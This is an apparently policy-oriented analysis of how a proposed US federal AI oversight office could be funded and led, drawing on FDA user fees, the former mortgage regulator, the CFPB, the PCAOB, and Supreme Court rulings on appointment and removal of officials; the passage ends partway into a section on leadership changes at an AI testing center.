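Until 1992, taxpayers paid for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and companies often waited years for a decision. BIO's *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), a leaflet from the biotechnology industry's trade group, attributes the delays to a shortage of resources. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies and use the money to hire reviewers. In fiscal 2025, companies paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and the annual fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA pools the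 fees, so a company's payment does not specifically fund the review of its own drug.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) reports that fees covered 7 percent of the program's costs in fiscal 1993 and 75 percent in 2023.

Congress grants this fee authority for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a letter that commits the agency to performance goals, such as deciding on applications within a set number of months. Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged. The current authority expires in September 2027, and the FDA published its proposed letter for the next five years on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for the final version to reach Congress.

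Companies take part in these talks more directly than patients do. On 2 April, officials went through the financial terms with two trade groups, whose representatives included people from Vertex, Eli Lilly and Bayer, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). On 20 April, consumer groups received an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers' access to data, according to separate minutes from the FDA (2026). The groups had earlier chances to comment, as this was the sixth such consultation, but the agency was not negotiating with them.

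The case against fees depends on this kind of bargaining. A single company cannot refuse to pay and still expect a review, but the industry as a whole has more power, because the FDA would lose most of its money for drug review if Congress let the law lapse. Congress is also used to passing terms that the industry has accepted.

### The rule that fees stop if appropriations fall

Congress wanted drug fees to add to the FDA's taxpayer funding, not replace it. The law therefore lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only if three conditions hold each year. The agency's general appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. An appropriations act must specify the fee amount. And the FDA must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation.

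The FDA easily met its funding and spending requirements in fiscal 2025. According to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, it needed at least $1.59 billion in general appropriations and had $3.52 billion. It also had to spend at least $288 million of appropriated money on drug review, and it spent $399 million. That year's full-year stopgap carried forward the previous year's fee figure, which was about $57 million too low, but let the FDA keep and spend anything it collected above that figure. The 2011 stopgap that limited the Patent Office's spending had no such clause.

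The floors have not kept appropriations growing with the agency's work. Appropriations can stay above a floor from 1997 and still shrink as a share of the budget. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) show that appropriations for the human drugs program fell from $689 million in fiscal 2021 to $685 million in 2026, while its fees rose from $1.31 billion to $1.81 billion. Across the whole agency, fees rose by about 32 percent and appropriations by about 4 percent.

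The rule also means that a modest cut in appropriations can cost an agency its fee revenue. If appropriated spending on drug review had been more than 28 percent lower in 2025, it would have fallen below the floor and put at risk the FDA's right to collect nearly $1.5 billion in fees. An AI office with a similar rule would face the same risk. If Congress required at least $60 million in appropriations before the office could collect $40 million in fees, a $1 million cut from that minimum could reduce the office's budget by $41 million.

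The FDA's formula includes an adjustment for sustained increases in applications. In fiscal 2025 it added $1.5 million to a revenue target of $1.48 billion, compared with $56 million for inflation. The sum may be small only because the FDA forecast little extra work. But hiring reviewers was still slow, and by the end of the year the FDA's main drug center had filled one of the four positions created under the adjustment. Fee income has grown mostly because each five-year deal set a higher base and added new tasks.

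### Review speed and safety after 1992

FDA reviews got faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites a fall in average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* quotes an investor, David Beier, who puts the average at 2.5 years before the fees and 10 months today. The two comparisons probably measure different things, since total time to approval can include months the company spends answering the FDA's questions. Neither separates the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra staff.

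By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. That March, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine on whether such deadlines affected safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the researchers took all the "new molecular entities" (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and checked whether the timing of approvals changed after the 1992 law. They then compared approval times with later safety problems, including market withdrawals and new warnings.

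After 1992, the FDA's decisions clustered in the two months before the deadline. According to HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later*, drugs approved that close to the deadline were more than five times as likely as comparison drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and more than four times as likely to need a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label.

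The researchers also compared these drugs with ones that missed the deadline, which caused fewer problems. Reviewers presumably had doubts about many of those drugs too. This weakens the objection that reviewers tend to use all the time allowed when they doubt a drug, so riskier drugs might pile up near the deadline even if nobody hurried. But withdrawals are rare enough that a handful of drugs could change the ratio a good deal.

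The FDA disputed the findings. Its own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, its drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. The deadline does require only a decision, not approval. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

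Even if the researchers are right, their study is better evidence against deadlines than against fees. They argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk, Psychiatric Times reports. Congress could charge companies fees without promising them anything about timing. In practice, though, companies bargain for deadlines, and the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 keeps the existing review goals, according to RAPS. An AI office that promised developers a finding within 30 days in return for their fees would take on the same risk.

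### The 2025 staff cuts at the FDA

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees. The department said it would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on other staff. BioSpace reported a warning from the regulatory analyst Alexander Gaffney that the layoffs could push spending below the legal minimum and cause a "catastrophic collapse" of the fee program.

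The FDA stayed above the floor that year. It kept collecting fees, and its unspent fee balance grew from $297 million to $414 million. Payroll paid from fees rose by 6 percent, and RAPS reported that industry negotiators asked in February 2026 why it had risen despite the layoffs. Spending on operations fell by a third, from $254 million to $168 million. These annual figures understate the effect of the layoffs, which began halfway through the fiscal year. Still, they show that guaranteed income does not stop a department from laying off the staff that income was meant to pay for.

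In August 2025, agency sources told Pink Sheet that the House spending bill provided enough money in total, but that the FDA might have to cut other programs to maintain the required spending on drug review (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*). The agency then asked to change the spending rules in the next five-year user fee agreement. Industry objected that the change could make the FDA more dependent on fees (Gingery, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*).

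So the companies were defending taxpayer funding, which counts against the view that they simply want to control their regulator. They want a well-staffed FDA because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* notes that the proposed agreement would require quarterly public updates on hiring and specific updates on restaffing. AI developers would have less reason to defend an AI office's staff, because the FRONTIER Act does not require them to get the office's approval before releasing a model.

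### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the yearly vote

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders so that the lenders can make new loans. From 1992 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated their financial safety. The two firms funded the office in proportion to their assets, but the office could spend the money only if Congress appropriated it, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO reported that the office had about $15.5 million and a professional staff of about 85 in fiscal 1997.

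The firms paid for this budget, so holding it down saved taxpayers nothing, but it could benefit the firms greatly. GAO's *Government-Sponsored Enterprises* described them in 2000 as large and politically influential.

On 4 June 2003, OFHEO reported to Congress that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were both "financially sound and well-managed", according to a Senate Banking Committee hearing record. Five days later, Freddie Mac announced that its top three executives were leaving amid an inquiry into its accounts. Walker (2005), the head of GAO, told the Senate that OFHEO had not detected the accounting irregularities early. When OFHEO wanted to examine the accounting at both firms, it had to wait for Congress to decide whether to approve the money. "It's up to appropriations," a spokesperson told Inside Mortgage Finance (*OFHEO accounting probe still lacks funds*).

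The office may have missed the warning signs because it had too little money or too much sympathy for the firms, but later events make sympathy less likely. In September 2004, still funded by the same two firms, it accused Fannie Mae of serious accounting violations, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. Fannie Mae could not refuse to pay the office's fees, but Congress could limit the office's spending. The office accused Fannie Mae's lobbyists of seeking language in an appropriations bill that would reduce the office's funding until it had a new director.

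Several bills in 2003 and 2004 would have exempted the firms' payments from annual appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight*, but none passed. In March 2008, GAO's *Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (Shear 2008) still argued for a single, stronger regulator. Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency that July in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. The agency sets its own budget, charges the firms for it, and can spend the money without an appropriation from Congress or an apportionment from the White House.

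The agency took control of both failing firms 38 days after the act became law. Its budget freedom came too late to prevent their collapse. Its later record is a poor test of the case against fees because the agency was running the firms that paid them.

The closest precedent for an AI office funded by very few companies is the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, the former mortgage regulator, which was funded by fees from the two companies it oversaw, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congressional appropriators controlled those fees, which made the office vulnerable to lobbying by the two companies. This control saved taxpayers no money, because the companies paid the fees.

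### The consumer bureau and the Federal Reserve's earnings

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it funded the agency through the Federal Reserve instead of appropriations or industry fees. The Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the Bureau's director determines to be reasonably necessary, up to a cap, from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. The banks the Bureau examines cannot threaten to withhold this money, so the case against fees does not apply. The Bureau is therefore a test of whether separate funding protects an agency from politicians.

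A lenders' association argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress did not approve the money each year. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. It does not have to be annual. An AI office's permanent fee fund, like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, should meet that test easily.

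A year later Congress cut the cap. House Republicans first proposed a cap of about $249 million a year, according to Accounting Today's *House finance budget bill nixes PCAOB, curbs CFPB funding*. They were using *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget changes by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Its Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not really about the budget. The parliamentarian decided that the Senate's first version, which set the cap at zero, broke that rule, according to American Banker's *Parliamentarian knocks CFPB funding cut out of megabill*. The law Trump signed on 4 July 2025 instead lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or from about $823 million to about $446 million.

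Permanent funding was therefore easier to cut than annual funding in one respect. A bare majority in the Senate could halve the Bureau's funding cap, whereas a minority can resist a cut in an ordinary appropriations bill because the bill normally needs 60 votes.

The administration then tried to cut off the Bureau's funding completely. Interest rates had risen, and the Federal Reserve was paying out more in interest than it earned. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest expenses. On that reading the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer, and Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, declined to request more money. The Bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026, according to Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026).

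Three federal district judges have since rejected this reading: Amy Berman Jackson in Washington, D.C., on 30 December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026, and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September. Aiken held that "earnings" ordinarily means revenue before expenses, and noted that the administration's reading deducted only one kind of expense. She also held that the acting director must request what the Bureau reasonably needs, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) notes that hers was the first ruling to find that the refusal to request funds also violated the constitutional separation of powers.

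The judges have the stronger argument about purpose, since it would be odd for Congress to design a stable source of money that disappeared whenever interest rates rose. But the opposing reading has serious defenders, including Kaplinsky (2026), who argues in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* that funding the Bureau when the Federal Reserve has no profits ignores settled accounting principles and raises a problem under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause.

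The administration had suspended the policy before Aiken ruled, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. But the Bureau appealed Davila's ruling to the Ninth Circuit in May (Ballard Spahr, *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit*, 2026), and no appeals court appears to have settled what "combined earnings" means. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the funding and guarantee it (Berry, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump could veto the bill.

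Court victories over funding have not restored the CFPB. Its staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 between January 2025 and July 2026, according to GAO figures cited in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The number might have fallen further if a federal appeals court had not blocked a plan to fire nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

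### The audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Of the four regulators, it most resembles the proposed AI office, because it also oversees private examiners.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from public companies and broker-dealers, not from the accounting firms it inspects. This sensibly answers the case against fees, because thousands of companies share the bill and an accounting firm that dislikes an inspection can threaten little of the board's income. An AI office would have fewer payers, but it could also charge developers for overseeing assessors and keep the assessors' own fees small.

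The Board's weak point is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members and must approve its budget. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the Board and give its work to the SEC. The House passed the plan 215 to 214 on 22 May, in the same bill that cut the CFPB's cap. Bramwell's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* reports that the plan would also have ended the support fees.

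On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the plan to abolish the Board broke the Byrd rule. Her office treated it as a change of policy rather than of the budget, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. Abolishing the Board would therefore have needed 60 votes, which made it harder than cutting the Bureau's budget, so the Senate dropped the plan and the Board survived.

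Opponents of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) were able to weaken it without abolishing it. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the Board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left that month. In June 2026, under new leadership, the Board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that required the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced plans to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

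*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the Board's 2027 budget is $350 million, down from about $400 million in 2025, and still needs the SEC's approval. The Board's own leaders chose the smaller budget, although the companies that pay for it can still afford the larger one.

### Who can still cut off the money

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | How |
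|---|---|---|
| FDA drug fees | Congress | By letting the five-year authority lapse, or by failing to meet the conditions on appropriations |
| Mortgage regulator's fees before 2008 | Appropriators | By limiting spending in the annual act |
| Mortgage regulator's fees since 2008 | Congress, or the agency's director | By a new law, or by setting a smaller budget |
| CFPB transfers | Congress, or possibly the Bureau's director | By lowering the cap, or by not asking for money, which three courts have found unlawful |
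| PCAOB support fees | The SEC, or Congress | By refusing to approve the budget, or by a new law |

The most important difference is that the FDA would lose its drug fees in September 2027 if Congress did nothing, while the other three regulators now in operation would keep their funding. An expiry date gives fee payers a chance to bargain, and the draft Great American AI Act would set one after only three years. A fee without an expiry date would give developers less leverage, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

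The CFPB and the PCAOB also suggest that fees don't protect an agency from everyone. Their funding didn't depend on Congress's attention each year, but an executive branch that wanted them to do less could replace their leaders. Fees help most against inattentive appropriators, who seem to be the testing center's main problem at present, and much less against a hostile president.

The wording of the law can close part of that gap. Aiken relied on the requirement that the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" what the Bureau needs. The June draft makes fees optional. If a director who wanted to shrink the AI center charged nothing, a court would therefore have much less reason to intervene than it had in the CFPB's case.

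## Who appoints and who can remove the head

Even an office with guaranteed funding depends on who chooses its head and who can dismiss the head after an unwelcome finding. A judge can tell an agency's head to ask for money, as Judge Aiken told the acting director of the consumer bureau, but can't make that person want the agency to succeed.

Congress can have the president nominate a head whom the Senate must confirm, or let the Secretary of Commerce appoint one alone. It can also reserve the post for a career civil servant, or replace the single head with a commission, whose members usually need Senate confirmation.

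| Type of head | Who selects | Who can dismiss | Time to fill the post | What happens in a vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential nominee | President, with the Senate's consent | President, for any reason | Often six months or more | An acting head serves, with a time limit |
| Secretary's appointee | Secretary | Secretary, for any reason unless a law says otherwise | As little as a day | Secretary picks a stand-in, with no general time limit |
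| Career executive | Secretary, after a competition | Secretary, for misconduct or poor performance | Usually several months | A colleague fills in |
| Commission | President, with the Senate's consent to each member | President, probably for any reason | Longest, because several people need confirmation | The other members continue if enough remain to vote |

The average wait for Senate confirmation rose from a little over two months under President Reagan to about six under President Biden. In autumn 2025 Senate Republicans began confirming lower-ranking nominees in large groups, which helps only nominees the majority already supports. From January, President Trump's nominees will face a Democratic Senate, which could reject a candidate it thought too close to AI developers. A head appointed by a Secretary would not need Senate confirmation.

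A career executive has the most formal protection. The Secretary needs a reason to dismiss one, and the executive can appeal. But the Secretary can remove a career executive from the top of an AI office without firing them, by reassigning them to another job. A new Secretary usually has to wait 120 days before doing this.

### The appointment clause in the FRONTIER Act

Section 2(21) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides that the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The bill has no other rules on how someone gets or keeps the job. It sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal, and it names no deputy to take over if the Under Secretary leaves.

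The clause sets no qualifications either. A Secretary could appoint someone who had never worked on AI, or someone who had left a frontier developer the week before. General federal ethics rules would limit the latter's work on matters involving that developer. The bill requires private assessors to demonstrate independence from the AI industry but has no similar requirement for the official who licenses them.

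Commerce's other under secretaries all need Senate confirmation. They include the heads of NIST, NOAA, the Patent and Trademark Office and the bureau that controls exports. The law sets especially detailed rules for the head of the patent office, who must have professional experience in patent or trademark law. The president can dismiss that person for any reason but must notify both houses of Congress.

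The AI post probably differs because of how the sponsors revised their bill. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, gave most of these duties to the center's director, whom the Secretary would appoint. The sponsors seem to have moved the duties to an official with a more senior title but kept the method of appointment.

An earlier Senate bill defined the post more carefully. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI safety in charge of a new review office. That official would apparently have needed Senate confirmation, like the department's other under secretaries.

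### Whether the Secretary may appoint this official

The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits Congress's choice of who appoints the head. The president must nominate *principal officers* of the United States, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may give the power to appoint *inferior officers* to the president alone, a court or the head of a department. The Secretary of Commerce heads a department, so the FRONTIER Act's method of appointment is lawful if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

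The Supreme Court considers federal employees officers only if they hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority under federal law. A director who only ran voluntary tests, as H.R. 9363 proposes, might not be an officer. An official who writes binding rules and grants licenses almost certainly would be, even if that official came from the career civil service.

The Supreme Court's test for an inferior officer comes from *Edmond v. United States* (1997). The Court upheld the Secretary of Transportation's appointment of civilian judges to a military appeals court for the Coast Guard because Senate-confirmed officials directed and supervised the judges' work at some level. Another official could remove the judges from their assignments without cause, and a higher court could review their decisions.

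*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appointed. They could cancel a company's patent, and the law let no superior in the executive branch review their decisions. The Supreme Court held that officials appointed by the Secretary alone could not have this final say. It fixed the problem by letting the head of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, review the decisions.

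In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a panel of medical experts by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The panel's recommendations determine which preventive services most private insurers must cover without charge. The Court held that the panel's members were inferior officers because the Secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect, even though a statute describes the panel as independent.

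An assessor that sued after the Under Secretary revoked its license would rely on *Arthrex*, since the FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the Under Secretary by name and never mentions an appeal to the Secretary. It could also argue that section 8 expressly gives the Secretary the final say on emergency orders, which suggests that Congress left the other decisions to the Under Secretary.

The government's reply looks stronger. The patent law in *Arthrex* prevented a superior from rehearing a case, and the FRONTIER Act contains no such bar. The Secretary could also dismiss the Under Secretary at any time, as in *Braidwood*. New regulations would go through public comment before taking effect, giving the Secretary time to stop them. The main uncertainty is whether the Commerce Department's general laws give the Secretary enough power to review a license decision. In *Braidwood*, the Court could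 rely on a statute that put the whole Public Health Service under its Secretary's supervision.

The appointment is therefore probably lawful, and a court that disagreed might let the Secretary review the Under Secretary's decisions, as the Supreme Court did for patents. Congress could prevent the dispute by writing this power of review into the statute, but that would also let the Secretary overrule the office's experts on any license. The Constitution requires an official appointed without Senate confirmation to have a superior, so Congress cannot use this method to create a regulator independent of the Secretary.

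### Who decides in an emergency

Emergency orders about an imminent catastrophic risk are less vulnerable to an Appointments Clause challenge because the Secretary, who is Senate-confirmed, issues them and only has to consult the Under Secretary.

The Secretary can act quickly and on limited evidence. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond before issuing one, but can skip that step if the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

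A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for judging such risks. A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore avoids the requirement. A provisional order never requires an assessment.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to write down the Under Secretary's advice. The Secretary must send Congress each emergency order within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. If the Under Secretary thought the order was a mistake, Congress might not find out.

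The Under Secretary's advice to stop a model would be even easier to hide, because the bill requires reports on orders the Secretary issues but not on warnings the Secretary rejects. A private assessor that finds an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the Secretary could also receive the warning before the Under Secretary does. Requiring the Under Secretary to give a written opinion, with a copy to the congressional committees, would preserve the Secretary's authority and leave a record of the advice.

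Section 8 makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the president cannot bypass it with a separate order. But the president can dismiss a Secretary who refuses to use it.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

When a law does not mention dismissal, whoever can appoint an official can normally remove them too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could therefore dismiss the Under Secretary for any reason or none. For most of the past century, Congress could change this rule for some agencies by allowing dismissal only for specified failings.

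In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to limit when a president can remove the leaders of some agencies. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that Congress could restrict removal because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

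In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberal leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision.

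On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it.

The opinion defines executive power broadly enough to cover an AI regulator. An agency exercises that power whenever it "executes" Congress's instructions against private parties, and the Court's first example was the FTC's power to make binding rules. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would write such rules for developers and revoke assessors' licenses.

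Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the framers' generation disagreed about it. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she called the decision "grievously wrong" and complained that the majority left the position of lower officials unclear.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not say whether a president may directly remove an inferior officer appointed by a department head. The answer would make little practical difference for the Under Secretary, because a president could tell the Secretary to dismiss the Under Secretary and could fire a Secretary who refused.

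Congress has sometimes protected inferior officers from dismissal, and the Supreme Court has twice upheld such protection. Before *Slaughter*, the Court described this exception to the President's removal power as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, so an Under Secretary who must write three sets of regulations would not qualify.

Protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal would also weaken the argument that the post is an inferior office, because in both *Edmond* and *Braidwood* the Supreme Court relied partly on a superior's power to remove the officers. Senate confirmation would solve that problem, but the president could then remove the Under Secretary at will under *Slaughter*. Congress probably cannot make a head with these powers independent of all politicians, but it can choose which one the head answers to.

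### What remains of fixed terms and commissions

Congress can give the head a fixed term, but that does not guarantee that the head will serve all of it. The Supreme Court held in 1897 that a president could remove a federal prosecutor before his four-year term was over. President Trump dismissed James Comey in the fourth year of Comey's ten-year term as FBI director. A fixed term may still make a dismissal more conspicuous, particularly if the term runs past the next election.

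A commission might also slow a president down, because its members share the power a single head would have. But after *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the members of the other party and leave their seats empty. Texas Public Radio reports that the decision effectively ends the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a commission of five with no more than three members from one party, requiring four votes would prevent one party's members from deciding alone. These rules work best against a president who wants the agency to act, because a president who wants it to do nothing can fire enough members to stop it. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump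 had fired Gwynne Wilcox, leaving it one member short of a quorum. An AI commission without a quorum could not license its first assessor, so the largest developers' duty to hire one would never begin.

Federal Reserve governors have so far kept their protection from removal. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could remain a governor while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) says the Court ruled narrowly, finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI office could hardly claim the Federal Reserve's history, which goes back to the early republic's national banks.

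The Court also left room for an agency that exercises no executive power. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the Court accepted that some offices have no power to execute the law. A body that tested models and reported its findings to Congress might therefore have a head whom the president could not dismiss. It would probably have to sit outside the Commerce Department, and it could not license assessors or write rules. Developers might not share unreleased models with it, since the center gets those models by agreement.

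If Congress tried to protect the head of an AI regulator from removal, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the office's powers intact. The U.S. Supreme Court notes that it has done this with other agencies. Congress would then have given the president more power than it intended. To take the powers back, it would need a new law, which the president could veto.

Congress could provide that the office's powers lapse if a court strikes down the head's protection from removal. That would discourage a president who valued the powers from challenging the protection. But a president who disliked the law could fire the head, win in court and end the regulation too.

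### Acting heads

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long a temporary official can fill a post that requires Senate confirmation. The outgoing head's first assistant normally takes over. The president can instead choose a Senate-confirmed official from elsewhere in the government, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 of the previous 365 days.

An acting head can usually serve for 210 days, or 300 if the vacancy arises around a new president's inauguration, and can also serve while a nomination is pending in the Senate. If someone serves unlawfully, the actions they take under duties that the law gives only to the head have no legal force. Agencies often avoid the time limit by delegating the head's other duties to an official who doesn't have the title of acting head.

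The Federal Vacancies Reform Act clearly applies when an official dies or resigns, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies when the president fires one. If it does, a president could remove a Senate-confirmed head and, on the same day, choose an acting replacement from a fairly wide pool.

None of these limits would apply to the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, because the post does not require Senate confirmation. A Secretary could have a deputy fill in for years. Unlike the Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act also sets no deadline for the first appointment.

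If Congress switched to Senate confirmation, it would need to provide for someone to run the office until the Senate confirmed the first head. The 1998 Act refers to officials who leave, so it may not cover a new post that nobody has held. The consumer bureau had this problem after Congress created it in July 2010. The law let the Treasury Secretary use some of the bureau's powers until the Senate confirmed a director, but two inspectors general concluded that those powers did not include new ones over payday lenders and other nonbank firms. President Obama installed Richard Cordray as director without a Senate vote in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

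If a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary is to lead the office, Congress would have to say who could issue the main rules before the Under Secretary is confirmed, so that the office could meet the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. The Secretary, who is already Senate-confirmed, is the obvious choice.

### Accountability and insulation

Roberts argues that the president should control agencies so that voters know whom to blame when one fails. He also doubts that independence removes politics, arguing that an agency the president cannot control often becomes more obedient to Congress. The mortgage regulator's experience before 2008 gives this some support, since the companies it oversaw could lobby the appropriators who set its budget.

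The argument for accountability is strong where an AI regulator must weigh benefits against risks. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone must decide, for example, whether a model's medical uses justify a small chance that it will help kill more than 50 people. Testing can improve the estimates of both benefit and risk, but it cannot determine how much risk the public should bear. An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a technical expert whom nobody can remove.

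The argument for insulation is stronger for test results, because whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus does not depend on who won the election. A head who can be fired at any time has a reason to delay releasing a bad result, or to avoid ordering the test. Senate confirmation helps a little, because senators can ask a nominee to promise to publish such results, but they cannot enforce the promise.

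Congress can protect the office's findings more easily than it can protect the head from removal. It could require the office to publish test results by a deadline, redacting only what security requires, and require a Secretary who rejects a finding to explain why in writing. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work. A publication rule for one office seems similar enough to survive a court challenge.

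Congress could also have a technical official below the head sign the findings. A useful model is the Commissioner for Patents, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints for five years and can dismiss only for misconduct or unsatisfactory performance. An AI official who certified test results and made no policy would have a better claim to this protection than the Under Secretary, although *Slaughter* leaves even that uncertain. The Congressional Research Service warns that the decision may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, which rest largely on 19th-century rulings.

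## How changes of leadership have affected technical work

The director of the existing testing center already serves on the terms that the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary. The Senate does not vote on the appointment, and no law protects the director from dismissal. Three people have led the center since April 2026, and in June it stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. Published accounts suggest that the turnover was not the cause, because the White House would have stopped the assessments from being published whoever was in charge.

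### Three heads in four months

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the center's first director in February 2024. Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office.

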